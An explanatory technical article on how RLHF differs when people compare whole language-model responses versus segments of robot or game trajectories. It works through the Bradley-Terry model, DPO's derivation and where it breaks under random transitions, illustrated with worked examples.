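# Preferences over trajectories and preferences over responses: how RLHF differs in sequential decision making

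## What is being compared when people judge a response or a trajectory?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's choices between examples of its behaviour. A person compares two examples and picks the better one. A program fits a scoring function to many such choices, and a training algorithm then adjusts the system until its behaviour scores well. The method suits tasks where people recognise good behaviour but cannot write down a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples.

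In RLHF for chatbots, the labeller (the person judging) usually reads two finished answers to the same question. For a robot or a game-playing program, the labeller usually watches two short video clips. One clip may start with the robot upright and the other with it already on the floor. Chance may affect what happens in both, and neither clip has to show how the task ends. These differences are easy to overlook because nearly the same formula turns both kinds of choice into scores.

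### A robot with a cup of water

Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup of water to a table. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including where the robot is, how fast it is moving, and how much water is in the cup. An *action* is a command the robot sends to its motors. The state then changes, and this *transition* can involve chance, since the same command sometimes makes the robot skid on a wet floor. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state.

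A *reward* is a number attached to each step, high for what the designer wants and low for what the designer does not want. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions from a start state to the end of an episode, meaning one complete attempt at the task. A *segment* is a stretch cut from a trajectory. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the *return* of a trajectory $\tau$ as

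$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h R(s_h,a_h),$$

where $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$, $H$ is the number of steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The same kind of sum over a segment is its *partial return*. Researchers call the whole package of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards, start states and discount factor a Markov decision process, "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action and not on the earlier history.

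The robot now has two routes to the table. It loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for delivering a full cup, with no discounting. The route over wet tiles takes two steps, but the water spills three times in ten. The route over the carpet takes four steps, and the water never spills. A run over the tiles therefore returns 8 without a spill and −2 with one, while a run over the carpet always returns 6.

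The *value* of an action in a state, written $Q$, is the expected return if the robot takes that action and then follows a given policy. For the tiles it is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−2) = 5, and for the carpet it is 6. The value of the state, written $V$, is the average of $Q$ over the policy's choices there, so a robot that tosses a coin at the fork has $V$ = 5.5. An action's *advantage* is $Q - V$, which is +0.5 for the carpet and −0.5 for the tiles. The *optimal advantage* compares the action with the best action in that state and assumes optimal behaviour afterwards, which gives 0 for the carpet and −1 for the tiles.

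A return describes one run, and a value describes what to expect over many. The two can point opposite ways. A lucky dry run over the tiles returns 8 against the carpet's 6, although the tiles were the worse choice by a full point. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the formula that shows where the luck comes in. The probability of a trajectory under policy $\pi$ is

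$$\Pr(\tau\mid\pi)=\rho_0(s_0)\times\prod_{h=0}^{H-1}\Big[p(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h)\times\pi(a_h\mid s_h)\Big].$$

Training can change only the factors $\pi(a_h\mid s_h)$. The start-state distribution $\rho_0$ and the transition probabilities $p$ belong to the world.

### A language model in the same terms

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt is the start state, each token is an action, and the transition appends the token to the text so far. This transition is deterministic, so every factor $p$ in Lambert's formula equals 1, and the probability of a response to a given prompt is the product of the model's token probabilities. Kaufmann and colleagues add that in this formulation the reward arrives only when the response is complete.

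Most work on language models uses a simpler framework, the *contextual bandit*, in which the learner sees a situation, takes one action and receives a payoff, which ends the episode. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) treats prompts as the states and whole responses as the actions. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) likewise uses a bandit formulation, based on the standard post-training pipeline. Each episode consists of one prompt and one response, and, as Lambert points out, the response does not determine the next prompt.

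The robot faces a sequential decision problem because turning towards the tiles changes which situations it will face next. It also has to find out by trial how wet tiles behave. In a bandit problem, the learner has no later situations to consider. Kaufmann and colleagues see the main appeal of the bandit framing as removing the need to explore the environment's dynamics and allowing simpler training methods.

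The token-by-token description is still correct for a language model, but treating the whole response as a single action loses little because the labeller judges the whole response anyway and the transitions are deterministic. A complete list of the robot's motor commands could also be treated as one action, but the outcome would still depend partly on the floor, and the robot could not correct a skid if the list were fixed in advance.

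### From choices to scores

Both kinds of data usually go through the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden score $S$ and that the probability of preferring item A to item B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{S(A)}}{e^{S(A)}+e^{S(B)}}=\sigma\big(S(A)-S(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88%, and a lead of 4 to 98%. Elo ratings in chess convert a difference in points into a chance of winning in the same way.

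A *reward model* is a network with parameters $\theta$ that learns these scores from the recorded choices. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(S_\theta(\text{chosen})-S_\theta(\text{rejected})\big)\big],$$

where the average runs over the recorded pairs. If the model puts the chosen item 2 points ahead, the pair adds about 0.13 to the loss before averaging. If it puts the chosen item 2 points behind, the pair adds about 2.13.

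What differs is the thing that gets a score. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, write out the two datasets side by side. A language record holds a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. A control record holds a preferred and a rejected trajectory, with no shared element. The scores are then

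$$S_\theta(x,y)=r_\theta(x,y)\quad\text{for a response},\qquad S_\theta(\tau)=\sum_h\gamma^h r_\theta(s_h,a_h)\quad\text{for a trajectory or segment}.$$

The reward model gives a response a single score as a whole, but it scores a trajectory by adding up rewards for the individual steps. Fitting the model to comparisons of trajectories therefore also means dividing the credit for a person's choice among the steps, and the preference label contains no information about how to divide it.

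The formula uses only the difference between the two summed scores, so adding the same amount to both leaves every prediction unchanged. If the clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward for every step also changes nothing, so comparing them cannot settle whether an average step is worth +1 or −1. In a task that can end early, the sign determines whether the agent gains by prolonging the episode or by cutting it short. A language model in the bandit picture gets one score per response, so the constant does no harm. Christiano and colleagues dealt with the ambiguity by rescaling the learned rewards to an average of zero. They had also removed early endings from their tasks, but that was because an episode that stops when the robot falls over reveals part of the goal.

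A labeller whose choices follow the formula, with the true returns as scores, prefers the lucky run across the wet tiles to the carpet run 88% of the time. This is not a problem in itself, because the reward model only has to learn that a full cup on the table is good and that each step counts against the run. During reinforcement learning, the agent then takes both routes many times and learns that the tiles do worse on average. This works only if labellers judge what happened rather than how wise the choice was, and if each route's outcomes occur in training as often as they really would.

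### Clips of simulated robots and Atari games

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the idea of learning behaviour from comparisons to two independent 2011 papers, one by Akrour and colleagues and the other by Cheng and colleagues. Christiano and colleagues applied it to deep neural networks in 2017, and their paper is the usual reference for RLHF in control.

Christiano and colleagues' system ran three processes at the same time. In the first, a policy acted in the environment and learned, by ordinary reinforcement learning, to collect more of the reward predicted by a reward model. The second process cut pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and sent them to a labeller to compare as short video clips. The third fitted the reward model to all the labeller's answers so far. The researchers trained several reward models and sent the pairs on which the models' predictions disagreed most,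 though in some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random.

The clips lasted between 1 and 2 seconds. Robot clips were 1.5 seconds long, or 15 to 60 time steps depending on the task, and Atari clips were 25 steps long. A labeller could choose either clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the researchers dropped pairs marked "can't tell". They also assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answered at random, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious, and the plain formula gives such mistakes a probability close to zero.

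On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human labels brought the policy close to what reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. With 1,400 labels from a program that knew the true reward, the method did slightly better than training on that reward directly, perhaps because the learned reward also credited behaviour that tends to come before success. On the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, human labels worked better than the program's. The labellers had been told to prefer an upright robot, which turned out to be useful guidance. The human results come from a single run per task, and one of the paper's authors did the labelling for two of the eight tasks, so small differences between results mean little.

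Results were more uneven on seven Atari games, each with 5,500 human labels. On most of them, human labels worked about as well as the program's labels or slightly worse. In Enduro, a racing game, labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, and the policy trained on their labels outperformed one trained on the real score with the same algorithm. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect this is because clips of that length can be confusing in Qbert.

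They also trained behaviours for which no reward function existed. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Each task with hired labellers took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time, at 3 to 5 seconds per answer.

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips. Single frames worked much worse in the robot tasks. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, and the researchers chose the shortest length at which people no longer spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. Akrour and colleagues had asked people about whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times the human effort.

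The clips generally began in different states because the researchers did not assume that they could *reset* the system, that is, return it to an earlier state and run a different continuation. They admit that this "complicates the interpretation of human comparisons". They therefore told Atari labellers to choose the clip in which better things happened and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, even if one agent had more lives left or had reached a higher level. These instructions asked people to judge a partial return and leave out the value of the start and end states. Whether people can do that is an empirical question that the good results on most tasks do not settle.

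### The same method on text

Two years later *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the scheme to language models. It kept the reward model and the reinforcement learning, but changed the starting point. Christiano and colleagues had begun with a randomly initialised policy, whose first clips showed more or less aimless movement. The language policy began as a copy of a pretrained model that could already write, and the reward model was built on the same network. This gave the researchers something to lose. They therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, and the objective, in the notation now common, became

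$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, the fixed policy that the trained policy should stay close to. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for differing from the reference policy.

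Researchers then used the method for summarising, answering questions with a web browser and following instructions. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT using the same methods, with slight differences in data collection. After that, many people took RLHF to mean this version.

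### The two kinds of data side by side

The table sets a typical pair of responses (a prompt-level preference) against a typical pair of segments (a trajectory-level preference).

| | Two responses to a prompt | Two segments of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Start state | The same prompt for both | Often different |
| Randomness of transitions | None: the chosen token is appended | Possible: skids, opponents, sensor noise |
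| Is the item complete? | Usually, up to the end of the response | Usually not: the task goes on after the clip |
| Length | Varies from response to response | Often fixed, for example 1 to 2 seconds |
| Action space | A vocabulary of tokens, or all possible responses if the whole response is one action | Motor commands or game controls |
| Initial policy | A pretrained language model | Traditionally a random network |
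| Another sample from the same start | Easy: run the prompt again | Needs a reset, which a simulator may offer and a physical robot rarely does exactly |

The first and last rows are related. Anyone with the model can easily generate two responses from the same prompt, and because they share a start, the value of that start doesn't affect the comparison. With a robot, researchers have to engineer a shared start.

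These are the usual practices, and every row has exceptions. Wilson and colleagues, whose 2012 work supplied the model for the clip comparisons, assumed they could reset their system to any state. Khorasani and colleagues use comparisons in which a labeller sees two possible actions in the same state of a control task. Akrour and colleagues showed people complete trajectories. Control tasks can also be deterministic. Lambert uses the textbook task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the equations of motion determine the next state from the present one. In a conversation over many turns, a language model faces transitions it does not control, because a person replies between its turns.

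## Why does a shared prompt simplify learning from preferences?

A reward model is only a means to a policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a language model directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) works because a quantity that is impractical to compute cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. With two clips of a robot, that quantity usually cancels only in part.

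### One prompt, two responses

DPO starts from the KL-penalised RLHF objective. For a single prompt $x$, a policy $\pi$ achieves

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

The best policy takes the reference policy's probabilities and raises or lowers each one according to the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

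The normalising term $Z(x)$, or partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, substitute its formula into the objective, which becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big).$$

The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. So $\pi^*$ is optimal and achieves a score of $\beta\log Z(x)$.

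The formula is exact but not much use as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues therefore turned the formula round and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses have the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and subtracting one from the other removes it:

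$$r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can report. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ gives the DPO loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\Big)\Big].$$

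This is the reward model's loss with the score replaced by $\beta$ times a log-probability ratio. Training raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones and gives the most weight to pairs that the current policy ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as the usual reinforcement learning in experiments on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

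Suppose a question has only two possible answers, with rewards of 2 and 0, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and $\beta$ is 1. Then $\log Z$ is 1.43, and the optimal policy gives the better answer 88% of the time. The log ratios of the optimal policy's probabilities to the reference policy's are 0.57 for the better answer and −1.43 for the other. Adding $\log Z$ to each log ratio recovers the rewards, but $\log Z$ cancels in the difference between them, which is 2 either way.

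An easy question might have two answers worth 12 and 10. The optimal policy again gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%, with the same two log ratios, but $\log Z$ is now 11.43. DPO cannot distinguish the two questions, and it doesn't need to, because the DPO paper proves that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves both the preferences and the optimal policy unchanged.

A labeller who compares answers across the two questions by reward will almost always choose the worse answer to the easy question, worth 10, over the better answer to the hard one, worth 2. The log ratios of the optimal policy imply the opposite choice 88% of the time. Training with DPO on that pair would therefore make the policy more likely to give the worse answer to the easy question and less likely to give the better answer to the hard one.

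The same problem arises with unpaired feedback, such as a thumbs-up on a single response. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, write $\beta\log Z(x)$ as $V^*(x)$, the value of the prompt. With only one response per prompt, this term doesn't cancel, so they train a second network to estimate it alongside the policy. They also show that replacing it with an arbitrary function would bias the policy's updates, because a different policy wrote the recorded responses. On the UltraFeedback dataset, with models of up to 3 billion parameters, their method clearly beat Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, an earlier method for unpaired feedback that treats $Z$ as constant across the prompts in a batch. The normalising term measures how good a situation is, and comparing responses to a shared prompt removes the need to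 estimate it.

### The same derivation, token by token

The derivation so far treats a whole response as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeat it with each token as an action, which brings it much closer to the robot's problem. They make three assumptions:

- Both responses start from the same prompt.
- The next state is always the current text with the chosen token appended.
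- Both responses run to a terminal state, after which there is no further reward.

In this setting a reward may arrive at every token, so a good token is one that leads to good text later as well as one that pays immediately. The value functions have to take account of the penalty for leaving the reference policy. For any state $s$ and action $a$, let

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\mid s,a\big],\qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta},$$

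where $s'$ is the next state. The optimal policy is then

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta}.$$

This is the one-prompt solution applied at a single state, with $Q^*$ in the role of the reward and $V^*$ in the role of $\beta\log Z$. (The 2024 paper folds $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ into $Q^*$, which changes the notation but not the policy.) Taking logarithms gives

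$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s).$$

The right-hand side is the token's optimal advantage in the regularised problem. It can be slightly positive because $V^*$ here is a soft average over actions rather than the value of the best action.

For text, the next state is certain, so the expectation in $Q^*$ is simply $V^*(s_{t+1})$. Each token's reward is therefore

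$$r(s_t,a_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

Adding these up over a response makes the intermediate values disappear, since each one appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the values along a three-token response are 3, 5, 4 and finally 0, the differences are −2, 1 and 4, which add up to 3, the value of the prompt. Over $T$ tokens,

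$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+V^*(s_0)-V^*(s_T).$$

The last term is zero because the response is complete, and $V^*(s_0)$ cancels between two responses to the same prompt, even if their lengths differ.

The resulting loss is the same as the original DPO loss because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. But the policy's log ratios now define a reward for every token. The 2024 paper proves that rewards of this form can represent any token-level reward function, up to changes that affect neither the preferences nor the optimal policy, provided that the compared responses start at the same state and end at a terminal one. Part of the argument shows that each reward function has its own $Q^*$ by working backwards from the last token. This works for text because each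 new token makes the text longer, so no state can recur. The paper notes that the proof fails in general decision processes, where an agent can return to a state it has already visited, as a robot does when it drives in a circle.

### What is left over for a general trajectory

Now let the transitions involve chance, and let the segment start and stop anywhere. The definition of $Q^*$ still holds, so the reward at step $t$ is

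$$r(s_t,a_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+V^*(s_t)-\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

The values no longer cancel from step to step, because the formula subtracts the value expected before the transition and the next step adds the value of the state that actually came up. Adding and subtracting $V^*(s_{t+1})$ separates the two. For a segment of $k$ steps without discounting,

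$$\underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}r(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{partial return}}=\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+\underbrace{V^*(s_0)}_{\text{start}}-\underbrace{V^*(s_k)}_{\text{end}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\Big(V^*(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big)}_{\text{chance}}.$$

DPO keeps only the log ratios. If people choose according to partial return, dropping the other terms is correct only when they cancel between the two segments being compared.

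The start term does not cancel when the two segments begin in states of different value. For example, a segment that begins with the robot upright and one that begins with it on the floor have different starting values, just as the easy and hard questions do.

The end term does not cancel when the segments stop in states of different value before the task is over. Suppose two clips of the water-carrying robot begin at the same spot and last two steps, with a reward of −1 per step, $\beta$ equal to 1 and no randomness. Both have a partial return of −2. One ends beside the table, where $V^*$ is 9, and the other in a far corner, where $V^*$ is 4. A labeller who counts only what happened in the clips has no reason to prefer either, so the labels split evenly. But the log ratios of the optimal policy differ by 5 in favour of the clip that ends beside the table, which implies a 99% preference for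 it. Fitting DPO to the even split would train the policy as if heading for the corner were as good as heading for the table.

The chance term measures luck, or how much better or worse the next state is than expected, given the action. It vanishes when transitions are deterministic, and it is small when the randomness has little effect on value. For example, a draught that moves the robot a centimetre on an open floor hardly matters, but a skid next to a staircase does. The term can also cancel if both segments are equally lucky, but this can't be relied on.

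An estimate of $V^*$ would handle the start and end terms, much as Richemond and colleagues' second network handles unpaired responses. The chance term also contains an expectation over next states that did not occur, so computing it also requires the transition probabilities or repeated trials from the same state.

These terms don't arise for a reward model trained on the same segments. It represents $r$ directly and sums it over each segment, so labels based on partial returns are the kind it needs. The terms appear when DPO rewrites the reward in terms of the optimal policy, because that policy depends on rewards after the segment ends, which a partial return leaves out.

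Language models that use tools fall between the two cases. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) derives a DPO loss for models that solve mathematics problems by writing and running code over several turns. One term in the derivation cancels because both attempts share a prompt. A second vanishes only if the transitions are deterministic, so the loss is valid only in that case. The condition is reasonable for this application, because the code the model writes determines the output. It is less safe to assume for agents in general. In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024), the environment returns feedback after every action, and this feedback becomes part of the next state. If the feedback comes from a website whose content changes, or from a person who might have answered differently, the second term does not vanish, even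 though every state is still text.

### DPO for deterministic decision processes

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) extends DPO to decision processes with deterministic transitions and a shared starting state for both trajectories. The trajectories never end, but a discount factor below 1 shrinks the value of distant states towards zero, so there is no end term. Together, these assumptions remove all three leftover terms. The problem is still harder than the one-prompt case because of how behaviour in one state affects the others.

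With a single prompt, the expected reward is an average weighted by the policy's own probabilities, so it changes in a straight line as those probabilities change. In a sequential problem, turning left more often at the first junction also changes how often the robot reaches every later junction. The expected return is then a complicated, non-linear function of the policy. Nika and colleagues avoid this by describing behaviour with an *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action:

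$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,a_t=a\mid\pi).$$

The expected return is proportional to the average reward under these shares, so it is linear again. The researchers also change the penalty to measure divergence between occupancy measures instead of between the policies' action probabilities. The shares must be consistent with each other, because a robot cannot spend time in a room without having entered it. One equation per state, called a Bellman flow constraint, expresses this requirement.

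The result is a convex optimisation problem, in which any stationary point is optimal. Solving it introduces one multiplier per state, and these multipliers turn out to be the optimal state values. Because the transitions are deterministic, the multipliers cancel along a trajectory just as $V^*$ does along a response, leaving only the one for the start state, which both trajectories share. The loss is

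$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\Big(\log\frac{d(s_t^+,a_t^+)}{d_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t^+,a_t^+)}-\log\frac{d(s_t^-,a_t^-)}{d_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t^-,a_t^-)}\Big)\Big)\Big],$$

where plus and minus mark the preferred and the rejected trajectory.

This loss looks just like DPO's but is much harder to use. A language model directly outputs the probabilities that the ordinary DPO loss needs, but a robot policy does not output its occupancy measure. The reference policy's occupancy measure is generally difficult to compute, and Nika and colleagues suggest treating the part of the loss that depends on it as a setting to tune. Since that part differs from one pair of trajectories to the next, a single tuned number would be a crude substitute. The minimiser of the loss may also violate the flow constraints, which means no policy could produce the time shares it describes. Training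 therefore has to search only among occupancy measures that satisfy the constraints. The policy then has to be recovered by dividing each state-action share by the total share for the state.

DPO can also be extended to deterministic control without occupancy measures. The general formula above penalises the policy's action probabilities at each step. With a shared start, complete trajectories and deterministic transitions, it reduces to a sum of ordinary log ratios, whether the actions are tokens or motor commands. The occupancy-measure formulation of Nika and colleagues gives a convex problem, which lets them compare DPO statistically with RLHF. They assume rewards linear in one set of features and occupancy measures log-linear in another. With $n$ comparisons and the best choice of $\beta$, DPO's error bound scales with $\sqrt{d_M/n}$, where $d_M$ is the number of parameters describing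 behaviour. RLHF's bound scales with $\sqrt{d_R/n}$, where $d_R$ is the number of parameters describing the reward.

In sequential tasks the reward is often simpler than the behaviour. "Bring the cup and don't spill" is a short description, but the motor commands that achieve it take much longer to describe. If behaviour took 1,000 parameters and the reward took 10, the factor $\sqrt{d_M/n}$ would be ten times $\sqrt{d_R/n}$. Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF does better in such cases. Their result assumes simplified models and exact optimisation, and they call for large-scale experiments to test it, but it gives a reason to keep a reward model in control tasks even when there is no randomness.

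### A shortcut that sometimes ends in a crash

As an example with made-up numbers, a robot chooses between two routes from the same start. The safe route always earns 1. The shortcut earns 2 with probability 0.8, but with probability 0.2 the robot crashes and earns −10. The reference policy picks each route with probability 0.5, and $\beta$ is 1. Because every run has the same start and is complete, only the chance term is left.

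The shortcut's expected return is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−10) = −0.4, which is 1.4 less than the safe route's. The optimal regularised policy therefore takes the shortcut with probability

$$\frac{e^{-0.4}}{e^{1}+e^{-0.4}}=\sigma(-1.4)=0.198.$$

Now suppose labellers compare one run over each route and choose according to the returns that the runs actually achieved, as the Bradley-Terry model describes. When the shortcut works, they prefer it with probability $\sigma(2-1)=0.731$. When it ends in a crash, they prefer it with probability $\sigma(-10-1)$, which is about 1 in 60,000. Overall, they favour the shortcut

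$$0.8\times 0.731+0.2\times 0.00002=58.5\%$$

of the time. DPO then has to fit this figure. The policy chooses only the route, so its log ratio is the same for a successful shortcut as for a crash. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta$ equal to 1, the preference that DPO predicts for the shortcut is simply the probability that the policy takes it. The best fit is therefore a policy that takes the shortcut with probability 0.585.

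| Policy | Takes the shortcut | Crashes per 100 runs | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50.0% | 10.0 | 0.30 |
| Optimal regularised | 19.8% | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| DPO on realised returns | 58.5% | 11.7 | 0.18 |

DPO has made the robot worse than a coin toss. Neither more labels nor a different mixture of recorded runs would help. The 58.5% figure is already the limit with unlimited labels, and the fit depends only on how often the shortcut is preferred when it is compared with the safe route.

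A preference is bounded, so a crash can lose a comparison only once, however bad it is. If the crash earned −1,000, the labellers would still favour the shortcut 58.5% of the time, even though its expected return would fall to −198. Averaging the labels over lucky and unlucky runs therefore does not give the same label as comparing average returns.

A reward model that scores outcomes avoids the error. Compared with arriving by the safe route, it learns to score arriving by the shortcut 1 point higher and crashing 11 points lower. Averaging these scores using the known transition probabilities gives −0.4 for the shortcut and 1 for the safe route, and optimising the regularised objective gives 0.198 again. Reinforcement learning does this averaging by repeated trial, as with the wet tiles.

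If the reward model receives only the start state and the chosen route, it has to give every shortcut run the same score. The best it can do is place the shortcut 0.34 points ahead, which reproduces the 58.5% and leads to the same bad policy. A separate reward model therefore solves the problem only if its score depends on the outcome of each run and the averaging over chance comes afterwards.

Learning the size of the penalty is also difficult. With a gap of 11 points, a crash wins about one comparison in 60,000 against a safe run, so −10 and −20 are hard to distinguish with a realistic dataset. Ranking the routes does not require that precision, because any crash score below −3 makes the safe route better, but the exact probability of 0.198 does require −10. Comparing crashes with other bad outcomes would help to estimate the penalty. Comparisons between a crash and a successful shortcut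 are also useful, but DPO can learn nothing from them because the policy took the same action in both runs.

The calculation also depends on what labellers judge. If they ignored luck and judged only the decision, by comparing optimal advantages, they would favour the shortcut 19.8% of the time and DPO would recover the optimal policy exactly.

### Treating the trajectory as one large response

One could reply that the one-prompt derivation assumes nothing about what a response contains, so the whole trajectory $\tau$, including the environment's transitions, can be treated as a single response. The formula for $\pi^*$ would then apply to it, the normalising term would cancel, and the chance term would never appear.

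Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Goal Tuning*, set up the problem this way. They keep a pretrained game-playing policy frozen and adjust only its goal embedding, a vector of numbers that tells the policy which task to perform. Their target is a distribution over entire trajectories. Writing $R(\tau)$ for the return and setting $\beta$ to 1, it is

$$p^*(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)}.$$

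Changing the goal changes only the policy's choices, so the transition probabilities cancel in the ratio $p_\theta(\tau)/p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)$, and the log of the ratio is a sum of action log ratios. This gives the DPO loss. In 17 Minecraft tasks, the method improved two pretrained policies by an average of 72.0% and 81.6% over their starting performance. These gains don't show that the method reaches the optimum of the objective.

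The shortcut example shows where the argument fails. Under the reference policy there are three possible trajectories: the safe route with probability 0.5, a successful shortcut with probability 0.4 and a crash with probability 0.1. Multiplying each by $e^{R(\tau)}$ and normalising gives the target:

| Trajectory | Return | Reference | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 1 | 0.500 | 0.315 |
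| Shortcut, arrives | 2 | 0.400 | 0.685 |
| Shortcut, crashes | −10 | 0.100 | 0.000001 |

Under the target, the robot takes the shortcut in 68.5% of runs and crashes in about one of every 650,000 shortcut runs. In the environment, one in five shortcut runs ends in a crash. No policy can achieve the target, because the robot chooses the route but the environment determines whether it crashes. The same step is harmless for a language model, because the policy chooses every token and can make any response as rare as the target requires.

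Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their family of policies generally cannot match the target exactly. Retraining the whole network would not fix this, since the mismatch lies in the transition probabilities, which the policy cannot change. The start state raises a similar problem. If it counts as part of the response, all trajectories share a single $Z$, which cancels even between runs with different starts. But the target then makes unlucky starts rarer, and the policy cannot change how often they occur.

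When no policy can match the target, Zhao and colleagues propose using the closest available one, as measured by $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta)$. In the example, that policy takes the shortcut 68.5% of the time, because it matches how often the target uses each route but cannot remove the crashes that are missing from the target. They describe this method as equivalent to fitting the preferences, but fitting the preferences gave a different rate here, 58.5%. Both rates are far above 19.8%.

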